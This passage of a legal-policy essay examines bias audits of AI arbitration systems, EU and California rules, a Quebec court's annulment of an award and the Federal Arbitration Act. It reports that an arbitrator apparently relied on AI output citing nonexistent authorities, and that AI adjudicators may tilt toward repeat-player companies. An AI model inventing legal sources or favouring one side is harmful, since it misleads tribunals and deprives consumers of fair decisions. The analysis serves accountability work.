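The results of an audit of one model version may not hold for the next, as the Kleros team found when it compared two versions of Claude. If an operator installs an update without announcing it, customers may rely on an audit of a version that is no longer in use.

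Checking each update for accuracy would not solve this. Suppose an update corrects ten mistakes that had helped consumers and introduces ten new ones that hurt them. The system makes the same number of mistakes as before, but consumers win 20 fewer cases. An operator should therefore print the model version on each award and rerun the paired test after every update, which takes little work once the 390 pairs exist.

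An auditor who wants more work from the operator has much the same incentive as an arbitrator who wants another appointment. The operator may also choose a narrow test, such as changing names alone, or publish only the results it likes. An audit with 80% power misses a real tilt one time in five. If the operator commissions three separate audits, the chance that at least one misses the tilt is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and the operator could publish only that one. Registering every audit in advance would prevent this. The operator could still pay for the audits if someone else chose the auditor and the operator could not suppress the report.

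### Rules that could require an audit

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of AI adjudicators. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which includes arbitration. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for certain biases, keep records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

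These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in dispute resolution and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

Even then, the Act may not produce the audit a consumer would want. For this category, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body. The bias examination concerns fundamental rights and unlawful discrimination, and being a one-shot party is not a protected characteristic like sex or ethnicity. A consumer group could argue that a tilt towards repeat players violates the right to a fair hearing, but the Act does not mention repeat players. It also does not govern ordinary American arbitration.

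California's Senate Bill 574 bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, but it does not require testing for bias. If an arbitrator relies on AI-generated information from outside the record, the parties must also have a chance to comment where practical, according to the bill's text in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 574* (2026). An earlier version would have made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award regardless of any AI use, but the legislature dropped that sentence. Reed Smith noted that an early 2026 draft had no penalties for arbitrators, and the final section on arbitrators has none either.

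The same law creates a possible use for an audit. California's State Bar runs a voluntary programme to certify arbitration providers, and the law requires a procedure for investigating complaints that a certified provider broke ethical standards. The State Bar may name a provider it finds at fault. A paired test that found bias could support such a complaint, but only against a provider that had chosen to be certified. Investigators could not use the law's power to demand records, which covers only mediations in which a party has no lawyer.

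Federal law may limit how far states can regulate AI in arbitration. *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a Senate analysis questioned the bill's rules for arbitrators but found few problems with its rules for lawyers. David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. He could imagine states allowing automated arbitration only under fairness or transparency rules, which might include audits.

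### The Canadian decision

In April 2026, a judge in Montreal set aside an award because the arbitrator had apparently let AI do part of his job. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

Osman, a company that runs a care home, claimed about C$1.2 million from Quebec's public health authority for a period when it had beds available but no residents. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because Osman's side had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. To support this ruling, he cited an article and several decisions that did not exist.

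In the judgment, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court relied on a procedural ground. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to have him decide the case himself. Sheehan did not consider whether the arbitrator was right about the deadline, because courts in Quebec, as in the United States, can't set an award aside for an ordinary mistake of law.

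The health authority argued that a finding that AI was involved required expert evidence. Sheehan disagreed, because the civil standard is the balance of probabilities and every legal authority the arbitrator had used for his own reasoning was fictitious. He inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He found that the breach had probably significantly affected the outcome, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

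Sheehan said that an award need not be overturned just because it contains a false citation or because AI helped to draft it. He mentioned bias among the risks of AI and said that companies' trade secrets make bias harder to detect, but he did not find that this award was biased. A skilfully written award with genuine citations and a slight bias would leave none of the evidence that decided this case.

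The decision may influence courts elsewhere, because Quebec's procedural ground resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that most courts applying the treaty require either a serious defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. American courts may be less receptive. Before the Canadian ruling, Horton doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award under the Federal Arbitration Act.

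The argument that succeeded in Quebec would also be much weaker if the parties had agreed to let AI decide. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests they would then have very little room to challenge the award. A company could therefore remove its customers' best argument by writing AI adjudication into its standard contract.

### Evans on the Federal Arbitration Act

No American court has decided whether an award made entirely by AI is enforceable. The first known challenge to an arbitrator's use of AI was *LaPaglia v. Valve*. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that LaPaglia claimed an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case, and argued that outsourcing a decision to AI is like outsourcing it to another person. A federal court dismissed his petition in December 2025 without ruling on that argument, because the petition raised no federal question and involved less than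 $75,000. Many consumers would face the same obstacle and have to try a state court instead.

In *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026), the lawyer David Evans argues that under the current Act, courts can't confirm an award made entirely by AI. He reasons that statutory words keep the ordinary meaning they had when Congress enacted them, and that in 1925 an arbitrator was a person. The grounds for setting an award aside also imply a human arbitrator, since they refer to corruption, partiality and misconduct. Parties may agree to let software decide, just as they may agree to toss a coin, but in his view a court can't confirm either result as an award.

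Imre Szalai disagrees, arguing that the Act was meant to let businesses choose efficient ways to settle disputes, and that this freedom should extend to AI. Evans replies that the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street* that parties can't add to the grounds for review, so they can't change the meaning of "arbitrator" either. That inference is open to challenge, because *Hall Street* limited what parties may ask a court to do, whereas the Act generally lets them decide who will hear their dispute.

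Evans thinks the AAA's AI arbitrator is probably lawful because a person reviews each award, can change it, and signs it. But he would treat the review as cosmetic if the arbitrator lacked the time, expertise or information to assess the draft, or if the institution discouraged changes. If the AAA's arbitrators missed most of the deliberate mistakes in the practice cases, a losing party could use that result to argue that the AI had really made the decision.

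He also proposes that Congress write new rules if it wants to allow fully automated awards. Operators would have to test their systems for bias and audit their training data, and a standard-form clause would not count as consent. Courts could examine how the system works and set an award aside for systematic bias. He mentions discriminatory bias in particular, so Congress would need to say whether bias towards repeat players also counts.

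### Whether a proven tilt would help a losing party

Evidence of a statistical tilt alone would probably not be enough to overturn an individual award, because it would not show that the tilt affected that case. In the example with 390 pairs, consumers lose 54% of cases against the known company, including 6% of all cases that they would have won against an unknown one. The chance that the company's name changed a particular losing consumer's result is 6 / 54, or about 11%, far below the balance of probabilities.

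A paired test on the consumer's own file would be much better evidence. If the consumer lost all ten runs with the company's real name and won all ten with an invented name, it would be hard to deny that the name mattered. An outcome audit can't provide this kind of evidence about a single case. To run the test, the consumer would need the original file, the same model version and the operator's cooperation, and a court might have to order all three.

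Even then, the consumer would have to use the result to establish a ground for vacating the award under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act. The closest ground is "evident partiality", but the section refers to partiality in the arbitrators. In the AAA's procedure, the arbitrator is the person who signs the award, and that person may not have known that the draft was biased. The human review that makes the award enforceable could therefore also protect it from a claim of bias. A consumer could argue that the arbitrator adopted the system's partiality along with its draft, but no court is known to have accepted that argument.

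A consumer would have a somewhat stronger argument if the provider knew about a failed audit and did not disclose it. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed business dealings with one of the parties. Courts would have to extend that reasoning from an arbitrator's finances to a provider's software.

Timing is another obstacle. A party has three months to challenge an award under the Federal Arbitration Act, and the limit is the same in Quebec. An audit published in November would come too late for someone who lost in January, even if it proved that the system had been biased all year.

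An audit would be more useful before a case begins or in a claim against the provider. A small contractor that knew the system was biased could refuse to use it, if its contract allowed. A consumer could ask a court to reject an unfair arbitration clause. A state attorney general could accuse a provider of deception for advertising its system as neutral after an audit had found bias. The evidence in such a claim would concern the provider's conduct across all its cases, so nobody would have to prove which losing customers should have won.
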